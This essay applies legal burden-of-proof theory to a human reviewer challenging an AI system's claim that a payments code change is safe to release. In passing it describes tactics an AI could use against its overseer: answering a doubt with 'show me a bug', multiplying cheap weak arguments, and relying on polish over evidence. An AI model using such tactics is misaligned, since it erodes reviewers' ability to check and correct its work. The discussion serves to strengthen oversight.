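# The burden of proof when a human overseer challenges an AI system's claim

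## What is in dispute when a person challenges an AI's claim

The burden of proof is the rule that decides which side in a dispute has to justify its position, and which side loses if neither can. Courts have long relied on such rules, and philosophers who study argument apply the same idea to ordinary discussion. It also matters in a newer setting, where a person overseeing an AI system's work has to decide whether to go along with a claim the system makes about that work without being able to check it fully.

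Suppose a company's AI system has just changed the program that pays the company's suppliers. It tells the reviewer, "This change to the payments program is safe to release", and cites a set of tests, all of which passed. The reviewer is the overseer, the person who examines the claim and decides whether to accept or act on it. The change affects the code that calculates amounts, and some suppliers bill in euros or yen, so the reviewer asks, "What about currency conversion?" The tests may cover it. If they don't, the passing results are no evidence that conversion works. A mistake there could be large, because yen amounts have no decimal places, and code that assumes two, as dollars have, can pay a supplier a hundred times too much or too little.

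A *claim* is a statement that a party puts forward as true and that the other side may ask it to support. The AI system has made at least two claims, that the tests passed and that the change is safe to release. The reviewer can confirm the first by running the tests again. The second follows from the first only if the tests exercise everything likely to go wrong, an assumption the system left unstated. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) discusses a similar gap in hiring, where an employer reads a model's score as evidence of an applicant's integrity. If the evidence supports only a narrower prediction, such as whether the person will stay in the job under certain conditions, the employer must defend the decision on that basis. Similarly, passing tests support a claim about whatever the tests cover, but the claim that the change is safe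 to release needs further support.

A *challenge* asks for support for a claim, or gives a reason to doubt it, without necessarily asserting the opposite. In *Burden of Proof*, the philosopher Walton (1988) models argument as a dialogue with rules, in which the simplest challenge is a why-question, a request for proof or explanation directed at whoever is committed to the statement. He separates a strict dispute, where each side must prove the opposite of the other's thesis, from a "weakly opposed difference of opinion", where only one side has something to prove and the other just throws doubt on the attempt. The question about currency conversion is weakly opposed, because the reviewer has not said that the change is unsafe. The reply "then show me the bug" would turn it into a strict dispute by giving the reviewer something to prove.

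Walton defines the *burden of proof* as an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), a formal treatment rooted in law, defines it by its consequence, which is that a party with the burden on a claim fails to establish that claim unless it brings the kind of argument or evidence the burden requires. Lawyers also separate the duty to bring some evidence from the risk of losing once all the evidence is in. In the example, the AI system has the burden if "safe to release" fails when nothing supports it on conversion, and the reviewer has the burden if the claim stands until somebody finds a fault.

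The *standard of proof* is how strong the case must be before the claim is accepted. Courts use several, from "more likely than not" to "beyond reasonable doubt". A lax reviewer might accept the claim after one added test in euros, while a strict one might want tests in every currency the company pays in and a rerun of last month's payments.

A *presumption* is a rule under which something counts as true until enough evidence appears against it. Walton gives the legal example of a person who vanishes without explanation. After more than seven years with no word, a court may presume that the person is dead until evidence turns up that they are alive. The company might have a similar rule that a change counts as safe once it passes the full set of tests. Under that rule, the test results carry far more weight, and the reviewer's doubt has to be strong enough to displace the presumption.

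### What the burden decides

When the evidence is good, it hardly matters who has the burden of proof. If the tests run payments in six currencies and the reviewer can read them, they settle the question. Similarly, according to a Legal Action Group text on English law, the legal burden on an issue matters only if the tribunal cannot make a finding on the evidence.

*Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a United States Supreme Court case, shows what happens then. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, objected to the education plan a Maryland school district had offered him and wanted the district to pay for a private school. After a three-day hearing, an administrative law judge thought the evidence was close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence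 in "equipoise" (evenly balanced), and ruled for the parents. The opinion mentions no new evidence between the two rulings, only the change in who bore the burden. The Supreme Court placed the burden on the party seeking relief, in this case the parents, so the district won.

The majority and Justice Breyer, in dissent, both remarked that ties of that kind are rare in court. Breyer noted that the hearing had produced ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits, and that judges rarely hesitate to decide even a close case on its merits. The problem probably comes up more often in software review, but there it is more likely to come from missing evidence than from extensive evidence that is evenly balanced. If there is no test of conversion and no record of whether anyone tried one, the burden of proof still decides the case.

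In such a case, a reviewer must be willing to answer "not shown" rather than pick whichever story sounds better. The Legal Action Group text describes an insurance claim for a lost ship in which the judge should not have chosen between the stories in this way. The insurers did not have to prove their alternative account of the loss, even on the balance of probabilities. The owners had not shown that their policy covered the loss, and that was enough for them to lose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls the burden of proof a mechanism for managing uncertainty, and adds that whoever decides must be able to gauge their own certainty and recognize when the evidence falls short. The paper is discussing AI judges, but the same condition applies to human reviewers.

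A burden of proof also brings an argument to an end. Walton takes seriously the complaint that argument on a controversial issue can go on forever, and he thinks the burden of proof is the only defense against it. If the parties fix the burden beforehand, they can tell after a finite number of moves whether one side has met it. This matters more when one party is an AI system that can always generate another reply.

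Who bears the burden of proof may also change what people do before any dispute. Justice Ginsburg, also dissenting in *Schaffer*, pointed out that the district designed a plan that met the boy's needs only after the federal court told it that it had to prove its case. This is only one instance, but a developer who knows that the claim will fail if conversion is untested has a reason to have the system test conversion first.

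### How the exchange differs from a trial

The reviewer's job is a form of what regulators and researchers call human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that the risks call for action. Technology may support this work, and an organization may divide it among several people. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe.

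The definition is based on harm and does not mention proof, so an overseer can do the job well and leave many claims undecided, provided that the dangerous ones do not get through. A court must reach a verdict between two parties, and its rules on the burden of proof suit that task. They fit an overseer's review somewhat less well.

The overseer is both the challenger and the judge. A trial gives these roles to different people, but a reviewer raises the doubt and then decides whether the answer is good enough. Nobody else is there to object if the reviewer asks for more after every good answer, or asks for almost nothing because the release is due that evening. The pressure toward leniency is well known, and Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the incentives that undermine oversight. Walton holds that the parties should ideally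 set the burden at the start of the dialogue, as the law sets it before a trial. Reviewers who write down in advance what evidence they will require for any change to the payments program get some protection against shifting the standard during the review.

An AI system also differs from a plaintiff, who doesn't receive the money if they fail to prove their case. When the system fails to support its claim, the change isn't released, and the people who wanted it bear the loss. Any incentive the burden of proof creates therefore has to work through the developers and the company.

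The AI system also holds most of the evidence. It made the change, ran the tests and has the record of failed attempts, while the reviewer may see only a summary. In *Schaffer*, the parents argued that nobody should have to prove facts known mainly to their opponent. The Court replied that Congress had already addressed the school district's natural advantage by letting parents examine all the school's records on their child and, if they disagree with the district's evaluation, get an independent one at public expense. The reviewer has equivalent protections only if the company provides the test code, the full logs, and a second engineer or tool that does not depend on the first system.

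Without such access, a challenger may be unable to pursue the challenge. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) analyzes court cases about AI and other automated systems and finds that many fail before trial because the challenger needs evidence to obtain disclosure and disclosure to obtain evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* objects on similar grounds to making a person disprove an unsupported inference, since that shifts the institution's burden to someone who may lack the means to meet it. Both papers are about outsiders challenging an institution. A reviewer who can delay a release is in a much stronger position, but still needs access to the logs to be better informed.

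The expense of a hearing limits how much people argue. The Supreme Court put the cost to a school district at roughly $8,000 to $12,000 per hearing. An AI system can add another page of reasons in seconds, while the reviewer needs as long as ever to read it, so the length and polish of its reply are poor guides to the strength of its case. For example, five paragraphs on how thorough the tests are don't show that any test covered a payment in yen.

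Finally, the overseer cannot check everything, so they have to ration challenges and let many claims pass without one. A court also hears only what the parties bring, but it can spend three days on a single question, while the reviewer may have a dozen changes to get through by evening. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the right cues of trouble have to be available and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Each step can fail in the payments case. The summary may omit which currencies the tests use. The reviewer may skim past a line that lists only dollars, or may read it and assume that another part of the program handles conversion. Explanations from the system help only partly, because explainability and transparency do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention, as Gaube and colleagues note from earlier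 research.

### Truth, acceptance and authority

When a reviewer challenges an AI's claim that a change to currency conversion is safe, the dispute may be about whether the change is safe, whether the reviewer should accept for now that it is, or who has the authority to release it. People easily move from one of these questions to another, but answering one does not answer the others.

Whether the change is safe, and whether the yen invoices will come out right, depends on the code and the payments it will handle, not on what anyone has shown. In an example from Walton, Alice says that nobody should smoke because it is unhealthy, while smoking a cigarette herself. A critic may fairly ask her to justify her position. If she can't, her advocacy is not reasonably persuasive, but that doesn't make what she said about smoking false. Similarly, a change may be flawless even if nobody has tested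 its conversion code.

Accepting a claim is a practical decision. Walton ties the burden of proof to decisions that must be made before the facts are known, and in which doing nothing is also a choice. Holding back the change does harm if, say, the old program has been paying some suppliers late. For such decisions, he recommends the cautious rule of committing to a conclusion only as firmly as to its weakest premise. It is nearly certain that the tests passed but doubtful that they cover currency conversion, so the conclusion "safe to release" is just as doubtful. A hundred more passing tests in dollars would not make it more certain.

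Courts resolve doubt more abruptly. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the party with the burden fails to discharge it, the court treats the fact as not having happened. In that case, which concerned the care of children, the court could not infer a current risk of harm from allegations of the same harm that it had not found true. An overseer has no reason to be so strict with a remaining doubt. A doubt too weak to block a release may still justify a restriction or an hour of monitoring. The reviewer can release the change for dollar payments only, or let it run for a few suppliers and check the first yen invoices by hand.

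Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill and willingness among the things an overseer needs in order to intervene. An organization may divide the authority among several roles. In their radiology example, a radiologist overrides a single output, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions. Some of this authority comes from statute. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override the output and stop the system.

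None of these powers depends on winning the argument. A reviewer with the right to block a release can block it for a poor reason, while an engineer on another team who has found a real fault may only be able to report it. Even a perfect demonstration that the change is safe would not give the AI system permission to release it. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. A reviewer is in that position if the release can go ahead despite their objections, even if the question about yen is a good one.

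## Three burdens: producing evidence, persuading, and answering a strong case

If the reviewer's question about yen is a good one, the AI system ought to answer it, but "ought" could mean three things here. The system may have to produce some evidence immediately or lose the point. It may lose the point at the end if the reviewer still has doubts. Or it may just be unwise to leave the question unanswered. Lawyers have used "burden of proof" for all three. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) separates them. It treats the burden of proof as largely an aspect of rational thinking, whatever the differences between legal systems, which is a reason to try its distinctions outside a courtroom.

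### What each burden requires

The *burden of production* is the duty to offer some evidence on an issue. In a common-law trial, the judge decides whether a party has met this burden before the issue goes to the jury. The standard is low. On some accounts a "scintilla" of evidence is enough, and on others there must be enough for reasonable people to disagree about the point. A party that falls short loses the issue as a matter of law, and the jury never considers it. Once a party has met the burden, it does not have to meet it again.

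The party with the *burden of persuasion* must prove a statement to a given standard, and loses the issue if it fails. Whoever decides the facts checks whether this burden has been met once all the evidence is in. The standard is "more probable than not" in civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. In their lecture slides *Burdens of proof and presumptions*, Prakken and Sartor (2018) identify this burden by asking who loses if the evidence is balanced at the end.

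The *tactical burden* arises from the state of the argument and is not assigned by law. A party has it whenever they would probably lose if the exchange stopped now, which the parties can estimate at any point. What a party must do to meet it depends on who has the burden of persuasion. The party with that burden has to convince the fact-finder, while the opponent only has to leave them in enough doubt. A party that ignores a tactical burden risks losing but faces no automatic penalty.

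Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, distinguish five burdens, adding a burden of claiming and a burden of questioning. Both arise early in a dispute, and no standard of proof applies to them because a party meets them by speaking up. Under a burden of claiming, a court disregards a point unless the party that benefits from it has claimed it. Dutch civil procedure requires the party to do so at the first possible stage. Under a burden of questioning, which Prakken and Sartor call a burden of contesting, a party concedes any claim it does not challenge. Dutch and Italian judges in civil cases must accept an uncontested factual claim even without evidence.

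A burden of claiming would be useful in the payments review. If the AI system's summary never mentions currency conversion, the reviewer shouldn't assume that conversion works. A burden of questioning fits less well, because the reviewer has to leave many claims unchallenged, and if silence counted as agreement, the claims nobody had looked at would be the easiest to establish.

### Self-defense in a murder trial

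In a criminal trial, the burdens of production and persuasion on a single issue can fall on different parties. Prakken and Sartor illustrate this with a murder case. The law defines murder as intentional killing, except in self-defense. The prosecution has both burdens for the killing and the intent. The defense has the burden of production for self-defense, since the prosecution can't be expected to bring evidence against every excuse the accused might offer. Once the defense has produced some evidence, the prosecution must persuade the court that the accused did not act in self-defense.

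Suppose the prosecution has proved the killing and the intent. If the trial ended here, the court would probably convict, so the defense has the tactical burden. The defense calls a witness who says the victim threatened the accused with a knife. The judge then decides whether reasonable people, knowing only this, could disagree about self-defense. If they could, the defense has met its burden of production, and the prosecution is now at risk of losing. Otherwise, the defense loses that issue as a matter of law.

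The prosecution therefore calls a witness who says that the accused had time to run away. If that testimony is likely to persuade the court, the tactical burden returns to the defense, which points out that the witness is a friend of the victim. The friendship makes the witness less reliable, but it is not evidence that there was a knife or that escape was impossible. It may still be enough, because the defense never had to prove self-defense. If the court still has a reasonable doubt at the end about whether the accused acted in self-defense, it must acquit.

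### The payments review, move by move

Suppose the company gives the AI system the burden of persuasion on the claim "safe to release", but the system doesn't have to show that its tests cover currency conversion until someone asks. The table shows one possible exchange.

| Move | Burden of production | Burden of persuasion | Tactical burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system claims that the change is safe and cites its passing tests. | System (met) | System | Reviewer |
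| 2. The reviewer asks, "What about currency conversion?" | System (not yet met on conversion) | System | System |
| 3. The system points to three passing tests that pay invoices in euros. | System (met) | System | Reviewer |
| 4. The reviewer replies that euros have two decimal places, like dollars, but yen have none. | System (met) | System | System |
| 5. The system says, "My tests pass, so now show me a bug." | System (met) | System | System |
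| 6. The system adds a test that pays an invoice in yen, and it passes. | System (met) | System | Reviewer |

Only the tactical burden passes back and forth. The burden of persuasion stays with the system because it concerns the final decision, and new evidence only changes how likely the system is to meet it. The burden of production never reaches the reviewer either. It requires only some evidence about conversion, which the euro tests provide, and after that it no longer matters.

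Legal writers disagree about whether the burden of production shifts between the parties. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) cites the evidence scholar Wigmore, who held that it does. An Australian legal article, Hearsay's *persuasive and evidentiary onuses in operation*, refers to "an evidentiary onus (or tactical burden)" that may shift to the defendant, as though the two were the same. Prakken and Sartor think that people who say the burden of production shifts are confusing it with the tactical burden. They draw on Williams's *Burdens and Standards in Civil Litigation* (2003), which insists on distinguishing the two.

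The disagreement is partly about words, but it makes a practical difference. If the euro tests had shifted a burden of production to the reviewer, the reviewer would lose the point immediately by failing to bring evidence. With only a tactical burden, the reviewer can say nothing more and still conclude, after further thought, that tests in euros don't settle the matter for yen.

The demand in move 5, "show me a bug", treats a tactical burden as a burden of persuasion. The reviewer did have a tactical burden after the euro tests, because the change would probably have gone out without a further objection. But the reviewer could meet it by raising enough doubt about whether the tests covered yen, and the point about decimal places did that. The reviewer never took on the separate task of proving that the change contains a fault. The demand also adds no evidence, so it leaves the burdens as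 they were after move 4.

The standard of proof determines how strong the reviewer's doubt must be. If the system only has to show that the change is more likely safe than not, the doubt must be strong enough to bring the probability that it is safe down to about half. Under a stricter standard, a weaker doubt is enough. In either case, the doubt has to bear on this particular claim. "Software always has bugs" is not enough, because it applies equally to every change the company has released.

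According to Prakken and Sartor, the parties in a trial have to guess how the adjudicator will compare their arguments. In the payments review, the reviewer is also the judge, so it is mostly the system that has to guess. The reviewer's tactical burden amounts to asking, "If I stopped here, would I approve this?" The reviewer could easily answer according to who spoke last. A confident reply to every objection may make the reviewer feel obliged to respond again, even when the reply contains nothing new.

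*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a protocol for a person deciding whether to accept a language model's answer. Acceptance depends only on the checks that the answer passes, and each check must have a limited chance of passing a false claim. This limit has to hold whatever the person and the model have said so far, because the model's replies can steer which questions the person asks next. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people judged the advice of human consultants. Many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

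On this approach, the yen test can count toward acceptance if the reviewer knows how often such a test would miss an error, but "show me a bug" cannot. The protocol also requires a figure for how often the reviewer carries out a check incorrectly. Whoever applies the protocol must supply both figures, and a company may not have good ones for its own reviewers.

### Premises and exceptions

In the murder case, the prosecution had to bring evidence of the killing and the intent without being asked, but could ignore self-defense until the defense raised it. Killing and intent are premises of the argument for murder, while self-defense is an exception to it. *Carneades*, a formal model described by Gordon and colleagues, has three kinds of condition. The arguer must always support an *ordinary premise*, but must support an *assumption* only if someone questions it. An *exception* defeats the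 argument if it holds, but the arguer can disregard it until the other side brings evidence for it. The arguer therefore has the burden of production for premises, and the respondent has it for exceptions.

The effect of the reviewer's question depends on whether test coverage of currency conversion is an assumption, an ordinary premise or an exception. In the table it was an assumption, so asking "What about currency conversion?" was enough to require an answer. If it were an ordinary premise, the system's claim would have been incomplete before anyone asked. If it were an exception, as in "the change is safe if the tests pass, unless they miss currency conversion", the question alone would change nothing. The reviewer would need evidence of a gap, such as test files containing only dollar invoices, and a reviewer who can see only the system's summary may be unable to get it.

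A similar issue arises with critical questions, which argumentation theorists use to probe common types of argument. If someone relies on an expert's opinion, for example, a critic can ask whether the expert is reliable or whether other experts agree. Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of what such questions do. In one, asking the question defeats the argument until the arguer answers, while in the other, the questioner must first support the question with some evidence. Their model allows for both, since some critical questions challenge assumptions and others point to exceptions.

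No argument could succeed if everything were a premise, because the AI system would then have to prove that nothing at all could go wrong. Prakken and Sartor point out that any statutory rule has exceptions and that lawmakers can't foresee them all. In the American case *Riggs v. Palmer*, a man killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance, and the court made an exception to inheritance law to stop him from profiting by his own wrong. A claim based on test results can have exceptions too, since someone may have altered the logs or the tests may have run on an old version of the program. The system can reasonably leave such possibilities aside until there is some sign of them.

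Currency conversion is different, because the passing tests support the claim about yen payments only if they cover conversion. It therefore makes sense to treat coverage as a premise, and as an ordinary premise if busy reviewers are likely to forget to ask about it. People may still disagree about how to classify a particular condition, and Prakken and Sartor note that the allocation of burdens can itself be disputed.

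In civil cases, a respondent who raises an exception generally has the burden of persuasion for it as well as the burden of production. Prakken and Sartor give the example of a plaintiff who says he has a contract with the defendant because she accepted his offer. If the defendant says that she was insane when she accepted, she must show that this is more likely than not, and she loses if the evidence about her sanity is balanced. But if she denies that she accepted, and attacks the credibility of the two witnesses who say she did, she only has to create doubt, because acceptance is part of the case the plaintiff has to prove.

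This limits the rule that an overseer needs only to raise doubt. Suppose that after move 6 the reviewer finds a log entry suggesting the yen test ran on last month's version of the program, but another entry suggests it ran on the current one. If the company follows the criminal-law pattern, the reviewer has produced enough evidence, and the system must show that it tested the right version. If the company follows the civil pattern, the reviewer must show that the system tested the wrong version, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the change goes out. For payments that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the criminal pattern seems better, especially since the system can rerun the test in a few minutes.

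### When an argument fails its burden

If the evidence on a point remains balanced, logic alone may not settle it. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* shows how a burden of persuasion can. The model begins by sorting arguments into accepted, rejected and undecided. An argument is accepted if all its counterarguments are rejected, rejected if at least one of them is accepted, and undecided otherwise. Two equally strong arguments for opposite conclusions are both undecided, as is any further argument that depends on one of them.

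In one of the paper's examples, a woman has intentionally shot and killed a robber in her house. The defense says that he was threatening her with a gun, the prosecution says that he was running away, and the evidence is inconclusive. On the basic rules, the argument for murder is undecided, which is no help to a court that has to convict or acquit. Calegari, Riveret and Sartor (2021), in *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*, offer a revised model that solves the problem with two rules for any argument *A* and a counterargument *B* that defeats it:

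- If *A* has the burden of persuasion, the model rejects *A* when *B* is accepted or undecided.
- If *A* does not have the burden, the model rejects *A* only when *B* is accepted.

The burden of persuasion also affects which arguments defeat others. When two arguments reach opposite conclusions, the one with the burden must be stronger to defeat the other, while the one without it need only be at least as strong. A tie therefore goes against the party with the burden, so the woman goes free.

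The same rules apply to the payments review. Suppose the system's report lists currency conversion among the functions it tested, but the test files the reviewer can open contain only dollar invoices. If neither piece of evidence is stronger, it is undecided whether the tests cover conversion. The argument that the change is safe depends on the tests covering conversion. Because that argument has the burden of persuasion, it fails under the model.

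The two papers differ on what else follows from such a failure. In *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, the prosecution has an explicit burden to show that the woman did not act in self-defense, and if it fails, the model accepts that she did. The 2021 model leaves self-defense undecided but still rejects the argument for murder. Prakken and Sartor make a related distinction in their slides. If a plaintiff fails to meet the ordinary burden on a claim, the claim remains undetermined. But if the law has explicitly reversed the burden, as when a doctor must prove that they were not negligent, the court assumes the opposite when that proof fails.

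In the payments example, the AI system bears the ordinary burden, so the reviewer can block the release without claiming to have found a fault.

Doubt about an intermediate step can defeat an argument just as doubt about its conclusion can. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* gives the example of a prosecution that relies on a witness to show that there was no self-defense. If the witness's reliability is in doubt, the prosecution has not met its burden. A passing yen test has a similar weakness if it compares the program's output with an expected amount that the AI system wrote itself. The reviewer may accept that the test passed, but if it is unclear whether the expected amount is correct, the test doesn't establish that the payment is correct.

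An argument that doesn't meet its burden of persuasion also can't defeat other arguments. Both papers use the example of a doctor who has harmed a patient and must prove that she took proper care. Her argument that she was careful fails because it is uncertain whether she followed the medical guidelines. It therefore can't defeat the patient's claim, and the doctor is liable even though nobody has established that she broke the guidelines.

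Suppose someone in the finance department wants to check the first yen invoices by hand unless the change has been shown to be safe. The AI system objects that the check is unnecessary because the change is safe. If its argument for safety has failed, the objection fails too, and the hand check should go ahead. Without a burden of persuasion, the argument for safety would merely be undecided, and so would the case for the hand check, so an unproved claim of safety could still prevent a precaution.

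## How much proof is enough

Courts usually describe standards of proof as states of mind, such as being convinced or having no reasonable doubt. A judge can explain these standards to a jury, but two reviewers at the same company could easily apply them differently to an argument for safety. Gordon and Walton consider such descriptions too imprecise for a general theory of argument, and they compare the arguments on each side instead.

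### Four standards of proof

In the model, an audience evaluates the arguments. In court this is the judge or jury, and in the payments review it is the reviewer. The audience gives each argument a weight from 0 to 1, based on how strong it finds the argument relative to the others. An argument counts only if it is *applicable*, which means that someone has put it forward and the audience assumes or accepts all of its premises and none of its exceptions.

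Suppose the reviewer gives a weight of 0.7 to the argument from the passing tests, and 0.5 to a second argument, that a similar change last spring caused no trouble. The doubt about currency conversion is an argument against the claim, and the reviewer gives it 0.4. The two strictest standards also need thresholds, which Gordon and Walton call α, β and γ. They leave the values to the rules of each dialogue, so suppose the company has chosen 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3.

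| Standard | What the claim needs | "Safe to release" |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for it | Met, with two arguments |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The strongest argument for it outweighs the strongest argument against it | Met, since 0.7 is more than 0.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | A preponderance; the strongest argument for it also exceeds α, and leads the strongest argument against it by more than β | Met, since 0.7 is more than 0.6, and the lead of 0.3 is more than 0.2 |
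| Beyond reasonable doubt | Clear and convincing evidence; the strongest argument against it also weighs less than γ | Not met, since 0.4 is not below 0.3 |

More support cannot fix the failure in the last row, because even a new argument for safety with a weight of 1.0 would leave the doubt at 0.4. The AI system has to answer the doubt, either by giving the reviewer a reason to lower its weight or by removing one of its premises. Tests in euros might lower the weight to 0.35, which is still too high. If the doubt rests on the premise that nothing tests a currency without decimal places, a yen test removes that premise and the argument no longer applies.

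Under the clear and convincing evidence standard, by contrast, a strong enough case can succeed even if nobody has answered a doubt. Suppose the doubt has a weight of 0.55 and the system's lead is 0.15, so the claim fails. A new supporting argument with a weight of 0.8 would raise the lead to 0.25, and the claim would pass. A company that wants its reviewers' doubts answered, not just outweighed, needs the limit γ.

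The lowest standard, a scintilla of evidence, is so weak that a claim and its opposite can both meet it. Here both do, since "safe" has two arguments and "not safe" has one. The standard is therefore useless for deciding on a release, but Gordon and Walton use it to test whether a party has met the burden of production. They consider the objection that any worthless argument would then be enough, and reply that the other side can attack its premises. On their account, a party can therefore meet the burden of production and later fail it. For example, if the reviewer discovers that someone had switched off the euro tests, the system again has no evidence on conversion.

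The model sets a separate standard of proof for each statement. The company could require proof beyond reasonable doubt that suppliers get the right amounts, but only a preponderance of evidence that the program runs no slower than before. It should be careful with premises, because a premise that meets its own standard counts as accepted, and any remaining doubt about it affects the conclusion only if the reviewer lowers the weight of the whole argument. If "the tests cover conversion" needs only a preponderance, a reviewer who barely accepts it might still give the argument for safety a weight of 0.7. That would violate Walton's cautious rule that a conclusion is only as firm as its weakest premise.

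### Why ten weak arguments don't make a strong one

Suppose the AI system now adds ten weak arguments, each worth 0.2, such as that the code compiles without warnings, that the change is short, and that the variable names follow the company's conventions. The strongest supporting argument still weighs 0.7, so the result is the same under all four standards. If the model added up the weights, support would rise from 1.2 to 3.2, far more than the weight of the doubt. Even without the test results, three of the weak arguments would total 0.6 and outweigh the doubt. An AI system can write such arguments with almost no effort, so it could easily exploit a rule that rewarded their number.

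Gordon and Walton refuse to add weights because arguments are rarely independent. Several of the system's ten arguments may depend on the same test run, and adding them would count that run several times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives a courtroom example of a similar mistake. In a trial for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, an expert witness multiplied the probabilities of six features of the robbers, including "man with a beard" and "man with a mustache", and calculated that a random couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of matching them all. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction. Multiplying is correct only for independent features, and a man with a beard may well be more likely than other men to have a mustache. The individual probabilities didn't come from any reliable method either.

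Combining arguments can even weaken a case. Gordon and Walton take an example from Prakken in which two witnesses make the same statement. Normally their agreement makes the statement more credible. But if they belong to a group whose members confirm each other's statements more often when the statements are false, their combined testimony is weaker evidence than either statement alone. Similarly, a passing test of yen conversion adds little to the case if the AI system wrote both the code and the expected amounts, because both may contain the same mistake.

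Even when only the strongest argument counts, the reviewer is still open to persuasion because they assign the weights. A more polished account of the same test results might lead the reviewer to raise the results' weight from 0.7 to 0.9 and lower the doubt's from 0.4 to 0.25. The claim would then pass the strictest standard without any new evidence.

The AI system can also join its ten weak arguments into one. The model does not limit how many premises an argument has, and the audience must judge how those premises depend on each other. A reviewer who would give each part 0.2 could give the whole 0.8. The company can't ban joined arguments outright, because some evidence is strong only in combination. A passing test in one currency may deserve 0.2, while passing tests in all the currencies the company uses deserve much more.

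The same rule can work against the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer has six doubts, one for each of six currencies, and each weighs 0.2. None reaches γ, so the claim passes as proved beyond reasonable doubt, although the chance that at least one of the doubts is right may be considerable. To make them count, the reviewer has to combine them into a single doubt about conversion. Whichever side combines its points, the other should ask whether one mistake could undermine them all. For example, an error in a shared table of expected amounts might make all six currency tests wrong.

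### A threshold based on the cost of mistakes

Gordon and Walton give no method for choosing α, β and γ. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, offers a way to derive a standard of proof from the harm of being wrong, though that standard is a probability.

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the change is safe. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly accepting the claim, and C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If the reviewer accepts, the change is faulty with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1. If the reviewer rejects, the expected cost is *p* × C2. Accepting is better when

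(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

Adding *p* × C1 to both sides gives C1 < *p* × (C1 + C2), and therefore

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a faulty release would cost the company $90,000, and holding back a sound one would cost $10,000 in late payments. To justify a release, the probability that the change is safe must exceed a threshold of 90 / (90 + 10), or 0.9. If the reviewer thinks the change is 85 percent likely to be safe, releasing it has an expected cost of $13,500 and holding it back has an expected cost of $8,500, so it should be held back. At 95 percent, releasing it has an expected cost of $4,500 and holding it back $9,500, so it should be released.

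The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, it is 0.5, which is how supporters of this approach interpret the civil standard. For criminal trials, *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) bases the ratio on the punishment an innocent person would suffer. If a wrongful murder conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. On the same scale, the threshold for shoplifting is about 0.57. Günther offers these figures only to show that the method can work, since the severity of a punishment is hard to measure. A company has an easier task because it can at least estimate its losses in money. It has good reason to demand less proof for a change to the wording on an invoice than for a change to the amounts.

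The simple formula leaves out the benefits of correct decisions. Günther starts from a fuller version, which replaces C1 with the advantage of rejecting a false claim over accepting it, and C2 with the advantage of accepting a true claim over rejecting it. Suppose releasing a sound change would also save the company $20,000 not counted in the $10,000. The advantage of accepting a true claim is then $30,000, and the threshold falls to 90/120, or 0.75. Günther gives correct convictions and correct acquittals the same value, because each does justice perfectly. Software is different, because releasing a good change and blocking a bad one can be worth quite different amounts.

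Precautions also change the threshold, so the same evidence can justify one action but not another. Suppose that checking the first yen invoices by hand would cost $1,000 and reduce the loss from a faulty release to $10,000. Releasing the change with this check is better than holding it back if (1 − *p*) × 10 + 1 is less than *p* × 10, in thousands of dollars, which requires *p* to be above 0.55. A reviewer who is 85 percent confident should therefore reject an unrestricted release but accept one with the hand check.

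With a threshold of 0.9, the company should expect at most one in ten accepted changes to be faulty, if the reviewer's probabilities are accurate. The rate will be lower if many of the accepted changes are well above the threshold, and it could be much higher if the reviewer is overconfident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thresholds of this kind limit the expected rate of error, and the actual rate may differ.

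The 0.9 is also on a different scale from the weights in the earlier example. A weight of 0.7 for the test results does not make the change 70 percent likely to be safe, and the weights for and against a claim need not add up to 1. The company therefore can't set α to 0.9 just because the cost formula gives 0.9.

### The dispute over probabilistic standards

Gordon and Walton reject all probabilistic standards, including attempts to equate a preponderance of the evidence with a probability of 0.51 or proof beyond reasonable doubt with 0.81. Their main objection is that probability theory applies only when people have statistics about how likely the claim was beforehand and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. People argue about facts because they lack these statistics, so a standard that requires them would defeat the purpose of arguing.

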